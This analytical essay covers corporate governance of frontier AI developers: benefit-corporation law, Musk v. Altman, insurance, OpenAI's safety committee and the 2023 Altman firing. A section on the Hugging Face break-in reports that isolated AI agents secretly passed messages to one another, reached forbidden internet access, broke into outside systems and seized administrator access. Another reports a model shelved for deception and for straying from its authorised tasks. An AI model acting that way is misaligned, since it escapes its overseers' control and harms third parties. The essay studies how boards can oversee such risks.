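An ordinary Delaware corporation's shareholders don't need a minimum holding to sue on its behalf, as Open Casebook points out. A company that adopts a public purpose becomes harder to sue because it does have a minimum, but this applies only to suits over the balancing requirement. On the statute's wording, a holder of a single share could still bring an oversight claim like Marchand's.

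A pension fund or a safety charity could afford $2 million of stock and might be willing to sue over a dangerous release, though most other investors would prefer the revenue. The fund or charity might have little evidence, because the company has to report on its public benefit only every two years, and only to stockholders unless its charter or bylaws require publication. It would also have to show that the decision failed the Delaware Code's lenient test for balancing. An investor who sued because the board delayed a release would face the same test, so public benefit status may be more useful for protecting a cautious board from its stockholders.

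### OpenAI's mission-only rule

OpenAI's charter goes further on safety and security issues. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), one of the restructuring agreements, requires the charter to make the company's directors consider "only the Mission" on these issues and to bar them from considering stockholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity.

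The rule excludes the company's extra $1 billion of profit from the decision about the imaginary model. The directors compare the users' $3 billion of benefit with the $40 billion of possible harm, and they should wait if the chance of a flaw is above 7.5 percent, so they should clearly wait at 20 percent. The threshold for society as a whole is a little higher, at 10 percent, because it counts the profit as a benefit.

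The mission can still give directors a reason to pursue profit. A director might argue that a delay would cost OpenAI the money it needs for research, or would give the lead to a less careful rival, and that humanity would be worse off either way. That argument could be sincere and even correct, but if the director's real motive were the share price, an outsider would find it very hard to prove.

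The rule's scope depends largely on what counts as a safety or security issue. The memorandum includes everything the Safety and Security Committee decides but does not otherwise define the term. Holding back a model because it may break into computers surely qualifies. Signing a computing contract so large that the company can't afford to hold back its next model looks like ordinary business, though it may have more effect on the release date. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, regrets in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying. A company could therefore put its mission first when it tests a model but still serve its investors by opposing a law that requires those tests.

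The attorneys general are the obvious enforcers of the rule. California can take a dispute under the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The OpenAI Foundation's directors owe fiduciary duties to the mission and to the public as its beneficiaries. According to Not For Private Gain, these duties mean that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the Foundation's directors failed to remove company directors who undermined the mission.

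The Foundation could also enforce the rule itself by replacing the company's directors, most of whom also sit on its own board. But it has some financial reason not to, because besides its shares it received a right to more stock if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain criticizes this right as an incentive to favor speed. Other stockholders can also remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote, so directors who apply the rule strictly could lose their seats for it.

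Stockholders might even challenge the rule in court, because the Delaware Code requires every public benefit corporation to balance profit with other interests. The memorandum relies on a different section, which lets a charter change how the board manages the company. That seems a reasonable basis, but an investor could still argue that the rule conflicts with the balancing requirement.

The rule is at least in the company's charter, formally its certificate of incorporation. OpenAI also publishes a statement of principles called the *OpenAI Charter*. In it, the company promises to stop competing with another developer and start assisting it if that developer is careful about safety and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The memorandum requires the company to publish these principles, but *Not For Private Gain* notes that the promise would legally bind the company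 only if it were in the certificate of incorporation.

### Musk v. Altman: can a donor enforce the purpose?

Attorneys general have many charities to supervise and may not want to fight a large employer, so a private person's right to sue could be valuable. Elon Musk tried to establish such a right when he sued OpenAI in August 2024. He claimed that the donations he made between 2016 and 2020, about $38 million in total, created a charitable trust, and that OpenAI breached it by turning itself into a profit-making business.

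OpenAI replied that a donor had no right to enforce such a trust. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers disagreed in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California until 1964, when the state's supreme court extended the right to people with a "special interest" in the trust, partly because it was difficult in practice for one office to do all the enforcement. A later court let a donor sue the University of California, Los Angeles for not filling a professorship as the gift required. Gonzalez Rogers reasoned that Musk had the same kind of interest, even though his money had passed through intermediary funds.

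Musk still had to prove that the donations came with conditions. A donation can create a trust only if it is for a specific purpose rather than the charity's general purposes. Musk said the conditions were that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and share its technology openly. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that the money had come without conditions, according to Michigan Public (2026). Musk wanted the court to transfer up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, dismantle the for-profit company and remove Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

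Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. It therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken a trust. Musk had three years to sue, and *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026) reports that the jury found he had known about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

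The ruling on who may sue helps donors somewhat, though another judge need not follow it. It does not help employees, customers or people harmed by a model. It would also not help against Anthropic, because its backers bought shares instead of donating to a charity. The deadline for suing is another obstacle. OpenAI changed over several years, and a donor who waits to see how far a gradual change will go may lose the right to sue over it.

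### Does insurance remove the deterrent?

Musk v. Altman was about a charity's purpose. When stockholders sue directors for damages, an insurer usually pays. Directors' and officers' insurance pays directors' costs directly when the company cannot, and repays the company when it covers them. Most listed companies also buy cover for investor suits against the company itself over misleading statements.

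Insurance that pays directors directly matters most after an oversight claim. Delaware lets a company pay its directors' legal fees in a suit brought on the company's behalf, but not a judgment or settlement, because the company would be paying itself. The company may buy insurance that covers both. Policies exclude deliberate fraud and crime, but the exclusion usually applies only after a final judgment, so directors have a strong reason to settle before a court decides whether they acted in bad faith.

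Liability insurance has gaps. James Deeken, a lawyer writing about the Blue Bell litigation, warns directors that neither the company nor an insurer may pay for a breach of a duty they did not know they had. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that Blue Bell's general liability insurers did not have to defend the stockholders' suit. General liability policies cover injuries to outsiders, and the stockholders were suing over their own losses.

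Critics say that insurance removes the deterrent, and the record mostly supports them. In *Outside Director Liability* (2006), Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found only 13 cases in about 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or legal costs themselves. When Boeing's directors settled one of the largest oversight claims ever brought, their insurers paid.

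Defenders reply that insurers discipline boards instead. A careless board pays more for cover or can't get it, so directors improve their procedures to keep premiums down. In *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), Tom Baker and Sean Griffith tested this by interviewing people in the insurance market. They found that underwriters examined a company's governance when setting the premium, but insurers did little to monitor the company afterwards. The premium was also too small a part of a large company's costs to change its conduct much.

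The price of this insurance would have little effect on a frontier developer, as some invented figures show. Suppose its directors have $500 million of cover and the imaginary model has its 20 percent chance of a flaw. If one disaster in four led to a claim that used up the whole policy, releasing today would add $25 million to the insurer's expected losses. Even if the insurer knew all this and charged the full $25 million, the company would lose only a fortieth of the $1 billion it gains by releasing early.

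The premium also reflects the risk of harm to investors rather than to outsiders. These insurers lose money when investors sue, so they watch for falls in the share price and misleading statements. A disaster that ruined thousands of outsiders but barely moved the share price might cost them nothing. Only insurance for harm to outsiders would cover it.

Abolishing directors' liability insurance would probably not help. Few qualified people would risk their savings to sit on a frontier developer's board, and those who did could pay only a tiny part of a $237.5 million settlement. Lawyers would also bring fewer suits without a policy to collect from, so fewer directors would have to explain under oath what they knew. It might be better to leave directors with a loss they can afford. For example, a developer could pay them partly in stock that they forfeit if they approve a release without reading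 the safety report.

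## Giving a board committee the power to stop a release

A board that meets every month or two can't follow each model through its tests, so large companies often assign a specialised risk to a few directors. The audit committee, which oversees a company's accounts, is the most developed example. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 let the audit committees of listed American companies hire their own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense. It also required them to set up a confidential channel for employees' complaints about the accounts. No such statute gives these powers to a frontier developer's safety committee, so the company has to grant similar ones in a charter, a contract or a board resolution.

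A committee that can stop a release needs six things.

| Need | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| A written scope | Executives can treat a dangerous decision as ordinary business |
| Early notice | Directors hear of a problem just before launch, when delay costs most |
| Its own access to staff and test results | Managers choose what the directors see |
| Paid expert support | Part-time directors can't check technical claims |
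| A right to delay or halt | The committee can only advise |
| A record of its decisions | Outsiders can't tell whether the committee uses its powers |

Early notice makes a delay less expensive. The imaginary model from the first section has a 20 percent chance of a dangerous flaw and needs another 90 days of tests. If the committee learns of the danger on launch day, waiting costs the company $1 billion in profit and saves it an expected $400 million. If the committee learns 60 days before launch and the tests start at once, the launch slips by only 30 days, which costs about $333 million at the same daily rate. Waiting is then the better choice for the company even on financial grounds alone, and the committee may never have to use its veto.

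### The powers of OpenAI's committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, can halt a release. Under the restructuring agreements, it also oversees safety and security practices while models are in development and can require the company to reduce a risk.

The best evidence that the committee uses these powers comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who testified in *Musk v. Altman*. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes him as saying there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Kolter added that the committee had asked for more information before its final review on many other occasions, which had also delayed models, and that nobody had pushed back.

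Kolter has an interest in making his committee look effective, but he was testifying in court, and two formal delays are more than outsiders knew of before. He did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A request that the company always grants works as well as an order, but the committee's power is tested only when the company objects. Executives may not have pushed back because they accept the committee's authority, or because the committee asked only for delays that did the company little harm. A public record of the date, length and reason for each delay would help outsiders decide between these explanations.

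The committee's written scope is also hard to judge, because OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions count as safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to publish the contract language that gives the committee a right to approve such decisions, along with the Foundation board's resolution setting out the committee's authority. It also asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

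OpenAI's staff use the Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The version in force in September 2026 dated from April 2025, before the restructuring, so it did not mention that the committee now belonged to the nonprofit's board or that it could stop a release. An employee who followed the framework exactly could have missed the committee's most important power. OpenAI had announced in August that it would update the framework.

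The restructuring agreements also require the company to publish an annual report on progress towards its mission, and the first became due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose in that report when the committee had delayed a model, what staff and money the company had given the committee, and how the committee had learned of safety incidents. It asked for specific numbers because a general statement that the committee has "adequate resources" would not let anyone compare one year with the next.

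### What OpenAI's staff knew before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data, during an internal OpenAI test of the models' hacking ability. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents copied several of Hugging Face's private code repositories and gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

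The following dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Not For Private Gain.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents on an internal service |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices such messages and some forbidden internet access |
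| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to the agents but decide not to stop the evaluation |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the service, and the security team opens an incident |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 11 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
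| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, then informs Hugging Face and the public |

OpenAI took nine days from the first commands on Hugging Face's servers to work out that its own models were responsible. This was 23 days after the June alert and about eight weeks after a team first noticed the agents' behavior. OpenAI says its security team discovered the activity internally, while Not For Private Gain stresses that Hugging Face had already gone public. Both accounts are correct, because OpenAI's alert concerned its own network and staff linked the two events four days after Hugging Face's announcement.

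OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but did not run it on these evaluations. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

It is much less clear what the committee knew during these weeks. When OpenAI first disclosed the incident on 21 July, after the harm had occurred, it said that the committee was overseeing the review and that staff were regularly briefing it on the new controls (OpenAI, 2026). In September, Not For Private Gain still did not know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. It seems unlikely that these part-time directors had been told, since by OpenAI's own account even the leaders who handled the 5 July incident didn't know about the agents' message board.

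A right to halt releases would not have prevented the break-in, because the model that did most of the damage was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. The committee's remit includes development, so it may have had authority over the test, but it could not have acted without hearing about the problem. Any developer that copies this design should give its committee explicit power over training runs and internal tests as well as launches.

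No committee of directors can meet quickly enough to stop an attack in progress. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Directors can ensure beforehand that such a rule exists, and they can review the decision to restart. On 7 July OpenAI resumed its evaluations after repairing only part of the problem, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. Before agreeing to a restart, a committee with access to the late-May observations could have asked why the agents had been sending one another messages. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who may approve a restart, but its published summary does not mention the committee.

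In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argues that developers should have to prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful actions. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but OpenAI calls them a goal it is still working towards. Directors on a board committee could review this documentation, and even an incomplete safety case would let them see which risks the staff had considered and question the gaps.

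### Expertise and time

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, founded a nonprofit that works on the same problem, and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He attends meetings of the company's board as a non-voting observer, which lets him follow its business without being responsible to its stockholders. In his government job, he recuses himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

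Christiano is unlikely to underrate the danger. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimates the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three years, though he describes these figures as rough personal beliefs, not the output of a model. He also writes that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry is on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that the public should judge developers by behavior it can verify from outside.

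Critics gave OpenAI limited credit for the appointment. The restructuring agreements gave the Foundation a year to have a second director who did not sit on the company's board, and Christiano's arrival met that requirement about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under the agreements, calls this the bare minimum. Pressure after the Hugging Face incident may well have influenced the timing, but Christiano could still be a good director, since he knows more about the technical problem than almost any other corporate director.

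The committee lacks time, and he can't make up for that. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone specifically to oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants and run its operations. The Foundation also had no chief executive. The restructuring agreements require the company to give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, so the committee has grounds to ask for more.

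Suppose the committee has five members who each give it two days a month, for a total of 120 working days a year. Reading the agents' 70,000 messages and files at one minute each would take about 146 eight-hour days, more than the committee has. Someone independent of management therefore has to decide which hundred messages the directors should see. Three or four full-time analysts who answered to the committee could do that, and their salaries would be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size.

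Without its own analysts, the committee relies on the company's. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denies this. Both sides agree that separate leaders now handle cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI's ability to improve itself (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). All of them report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. If Jain also presents their findings to the committee, one executive could decide what the directors hear.

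### Three dismissals and a letter to the committee

Employees often know about a problem before it appears in any formal report, and they will be less willing to tell a director if they think they could lose their jobs for it. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

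The three gave their side in a letter to the committee and two internal advisory groups. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that OpenAI was writing its policies for that investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been working with outsiders on an agreement among companies to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed. Wang had access to an executive's inbox and had already asked the IT department to remove that access when she accidentally opened a sensitive email. She reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information to the press.

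The public evidence does not settle who is right. A developer has to protect some information, such as details that would help attackers, and it can't let each researcher decide alone what to share. But the effect on the committee depends less on whether these three broke a rule than on what their former colleagues now believe the rules are. According to the letter, if conduct that was normal a month earlier can lead to sudden dismissal, everyone at the company has to guess what is allowed. Its writers have an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. Employees who are unsure whether they may discuss a failed test will probably keep quiet about it.

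Balesni's work involved direct discussions with board members, so directors had some informal contact with safety staff. The three also wrote that they wanted the committee to hear certain things from them directly, which suggests it had not heard their side before they lost their jobs. At many listed companies, the audit committee must approve the dismissal of the head of internal audit, because executives could otherwise remove the person who checks their work. A safety committee could have a similar right over senior safety staff, or at least receive notice and speak to the employee privately before a dismissal takes effect. The company could still fire someone for a genuine breach, but executives would have to explain the dismissal to directors first.

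### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

In August, OpenAI delayed its next major model, Astra, while it reconsidered its safety practices. In late September it dropped the planned October release of one version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

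This is the strongest public example of OpenAI giving up a planned release because of test results, but it is unclear who made the decision. Jain, who explained it, is an executive, and the committee may have ordered the delay, approved it or only heard about it. The model can't be one of the two that Kolter mentioned, because the trial ended in May.

If executives made the decision alone, they deserve credit, but the episode provides no evidence about the committee. Different executives, or the same ones with less money, might have released the model. If the committee forced the decision, the episode is evidence that its veto works even when a delay is expensive, and OpenAI would strengthen its own case by saying so. It could do this in one sentence stating who proposed the delay and who approved it, without publishing sensitive test results.

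### What outside assessors add

Outside testers can give a committee information that management did not write. METR (2026) disclosed that it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its public post. A report produced on those terms may be accurate, but readers can't know what the company would have blocked.

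On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names the first four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly serve OpenAI's researchers.

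Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out terms that could help the committee considerably. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. It takes no payment from OpenAI and controls what its report concludes. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from the public version, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But the committee will receive the complete findings, so it may learn about the kind of model that attacked Hugging Face even though the public will not. Transluce can also bring disputes over access directly to the committee.

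Management still controls much of the process. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, although Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the program does not meet Altman's promise. Safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

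These criticisms are fair, but a pilot with limited access is still much better for the committee than relying entirely on management's summaries. The more serious weakness is that OpenAI's management negotiates the terms. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a listed company's audit committee appoints, pays and oversees the outside auditor. OpenAI's committee could do the same with its assessors, so that their next contract would not depend on executives embarrassed by their findings.

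### Anthropic: notice to the trustees and a delay by the chief executive

Anthropic's board has its own safety and risk committee. Under Delaware law, a board committee has only the powers that the board or the bylaws give it, and the board can normally take them back. Anthropic's committee can therefore hold back a model only if the directors have delegated that power. Otherwise it has to persuade the full board, where the co-founders' side needs only a tie to defeat a motion to delay. OpenAI's committee has an advantage because it sits in a separate organisation with a contractual right against the company, though the same people fill most seats on both boards.

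The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust also receive some notice of releases. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. If they decided that the safeguards were, they had to share the decision and the supporting evidence with the board and the trust before going ahead.

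The 2024 policy set no minimum period for this notice. If the trustees hear about a dangerous model the evening before launch, they can do little except phone their directors, who would still have to call a meeting and win a vote. With 60 days' notice, they could commission an outside review before the launch. A fixed notice period would be a small burden on Anthropic for models that raise no concerns, since staff could prepare for launch while the trustees read the evidence.

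Anthropic has recently shown that it will slow down voluntarily. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the initial training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees towards work such as alignment (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

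Training is a sensible stage at which to wait, because a delay then costs the company less than pulling a finished product. The company has not yet promised the new model to customers, and its existing models stay on sale. Postponing training also prevents risks that arise inside the company before release, which a veto over launches would not. The announcement came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when executives might have been especially reluctant to disappoint investors.

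Management seems to deserve the credit for the delay. Both news reports present it as Anthropic's decision, with Amodei explaining it, and neither describes any role for the directors or the trustees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says of building AI safely that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He does not explain there who "we" would be if the chief executive and the board disagreed. The board may have discussed the delay and agreed with it, as a good board would. But a delay that the chief executive wants can't show whether the directors could impose one that he opposed.

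## Testing whether a board can use its power: OpenAI in November 2023

If a chief executive refuses to delay a release, the directors' last resort is to replace him. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on Friday, 17 November 2023, and he was back by the following Tuesday night. The episode is the best evidence of what can happen when a frontier developer's board uses its greatest power, although the directors were not trying to stop a release.

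### From dismissal to return

The directors clearly had the legal right to dismiss Altman. They sat on the board of the OpenAI nonprofit, which controlled the whole business, and investors had no vote on who served on the board. Besides Altman, the board consisted of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. When it announced the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) noted that the independent directors held no stock. Sutskever and the independent directors together had a majority of four to two.

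Those four signed the dismissal on 16 November and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (2026). The next day they told staff and the public that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, expecting him to stay on as president. He quit within hours. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) lists the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, among three more people who left that day.

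Nobody had warned Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion. "Surprises are bad," its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Monday (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). Nadella later testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors about why they had fired Altman, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

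Over the weekend the directors briefly discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* of October 2025, Sutskever says that he opposed the idea and that practical obstacles ended the talks. On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Shear then threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence against Altman, according to DeepLearning.AI's *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

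The American Bazaar reports that Microsoft completed the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire OpenAI's staff in only 24 hours. Nadella offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and every other OpenAI employee. By Monday, hundreds of employees had signed a letter threatening to accept. Gizmodo's *Former OpenAI Exec Explains Why He Tried to Do a Coup* counts 738 signatures and Field counts more than 750, probably because people kept signing. OpenAI had about 770 employees, so even the lower figure is roughly 96 percent of the staff. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed.

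Altman returned as chief executive on Tuesday. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

### What later evidence corrected

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published, it attributed the decision to a loss of trust in Altman, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This contradicted what many people had guessed at the time, that the directors had learned of a dangerous technical advance.

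Safety still mattered to the dispute, because directors who can't rely on the chief executive's reports can't judge whether a model is safe, even if no particular model has alarmed them. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*). According to the New Yorker investigation quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, McCauley heard from an employee, not from Altman, that Microsoft had released an early model in India without a required safety review.

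Most of the screenshots in the 52-page memo that Sutskever sent to the independent directors came from Murati, although early accounts described her as Altman's ally. According to Field, Toner testified that Murati wanted to see "which way the wind would blow" and did not realize "that she was the wind". If Murati had told employees that her own complaints had contributed to the decision to fire Altman, some of them might have hesitated to sign the letter supporting him.

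WilmerHale's review has its own weaknesses. The directors who dismissed Altman demanded an investigation as a condition of leaving, according to *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, an interview with one of the New Yorker's reporters. The new board then commissioned it and released only a summary. Mowshowitz calls the investigation "mostly fake". The review's criticism of the old board's haste is still credible, because Sutskever, who voted for the dismissal, made the same criticism under oath.

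### Why the directors gave way

Altman has since said that "the board had the legal ability to fire me" but that "in practice it didn't quite work", according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. Poor preparation, employees' wealth, Microsoft's offer and investors' money could each help explain why.

The evidence for poor preparation is the most direct. WilmerHale found that the directors acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer their concerns. Sutskever's memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether a model had to go before OpenAI's deployment safety board. In his deposition, Sutskever said that he had relied on Murati without asking the lawyer whose opinion was in question, and that it had not occurred to him to check. He also said he had not expected employees to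 feel strongly about the dismissal, and he blamed the rush on the board's inexperience.

Employees had a financial reason to want Altman back quickly. The Information reported that investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy up to $1 billion of stock from employees and other holders at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, nearly three times the $29 billion valuation at the previous sale. If employees had sold the full $1 billion in equal shares, each would have received about $1.3 million, though their holdings varied greatly. Once several hundred colleagues had signed the letter, anyone who refused also risked being left at an emptied company with worthless stock.

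It is harder to show that money decided the matter. The signatories' letter criticized the board's process and the damage to OpenAI's mission without mentioning their own finances, but people seldom mention those in such a letter. Sutskever signed it and later testified that he had not been worried about losing his stake. Many of the others could also have signed out of loyalty to Altman and fear for the company's work.

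Microsoft's offer best explains why the directors could not let employees leave. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman. Toner replied, in Sutskever's recollection, that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. A director who holds that view will not yield to a threat to ruin the company. But if the employees moved to Microsoft, they would continue the same work under Altman, without a nonprofit board above them. By giving way, the directors at least kept the nonprofit in control and secured an investigation.

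Microsoft could also afford the offer. Even at an average of $1 million a year each, 770 employees would have cost it $770 million a year, about 6 percent of what it had already invested in OpenAI.

Investors could also withhold money. Some were pulling out of the share sale and considering valuing OpenAI's stock at zero, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of the New Yorker's investigation, reports that Thrive put its investment on hold and would proceed only if Altman returned. The sale resumed as soon as he did. This pressure worked largely through the employees, who would have lost the proceeds. Microsoft had more leverage because it supplied OpenAI's servers. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" without them, but Microsoft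 seems not to have needed to threaten to withhold them.

### Does profit always defeat formal governance?

The law professor Roberto Tallarita argued from these events in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) that a company serious about a social purpose has to limit the power of both investors and executives, and that even an inventive structure will struggle to contain the profit motive (as reported in Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance*, 2023). A few months later, in *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose* (2024), he warned policymakers against relying on AI companies to regulate themselves.

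Tallarita borrows the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who use it for the tendency of listed companies to abandon social commitments under market pressure. Their argument starts with a bidder who plans to raise a company's profits by polluting and offers $10 a share above the market price. A stockholder with 1,000 shares gains $10,000 by selling. She would give up $50,000 to prevent the pollution if the choice were hers alone, but there is only a one in 10,000 chance that her shares will decide the outcome. If she feels responsible only to that extent, she weighs the pollution at only $5 against that gain and sells.

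Other stockholders reason the same way, so the bidder can win even if most of them would prefer a clean company. Directors who foresee such a bid may start polluting before it comes, to keep their jobs. Many directors also believe, often wrongly, that the law requires them to maximize profit.

Hart and Zingales suggest protecting a company with charter restrictions, shares with unequal votes or a board like a charitable foundation's. OpenAI already had a nonprofit board in 2023, and no hostile bidder could have bought control. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* therefore extends the theory to employees and suppliers who hold large stakes in a company's future profits and can cripple it by withholding labor or computing power. It calls them "superstakeholders". OpenAI had protected its board against stockholders, who had little power anyway, but not against superstakeholders.

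Toner and McCauley concluded in 2024 that self-governance could not withstand the profit motive, as Jobs & Hire's *Ex-OpenAI Board Members Casting Doubt on Altman’s Leadership* (2024) reports. They have reason to blame the structure rather than their own conduct, but they also know better than most how strong the pressure was.

One counterargument is that a better prepared board could have succeeded in removing Sam Altman. It would have checked its evidence, secured Murati's public support, given Microsoft a reason within hours and told employees what would happen to the share sale. The employees' main public complaint was about the process, which the directors could have improved. The directors also chose the most provocative measure available. When a board delays a release by 90 days, employees keep their jobs, their shares and their chief executive. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee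 has since obtained two delays with no publicly known employee revolt.

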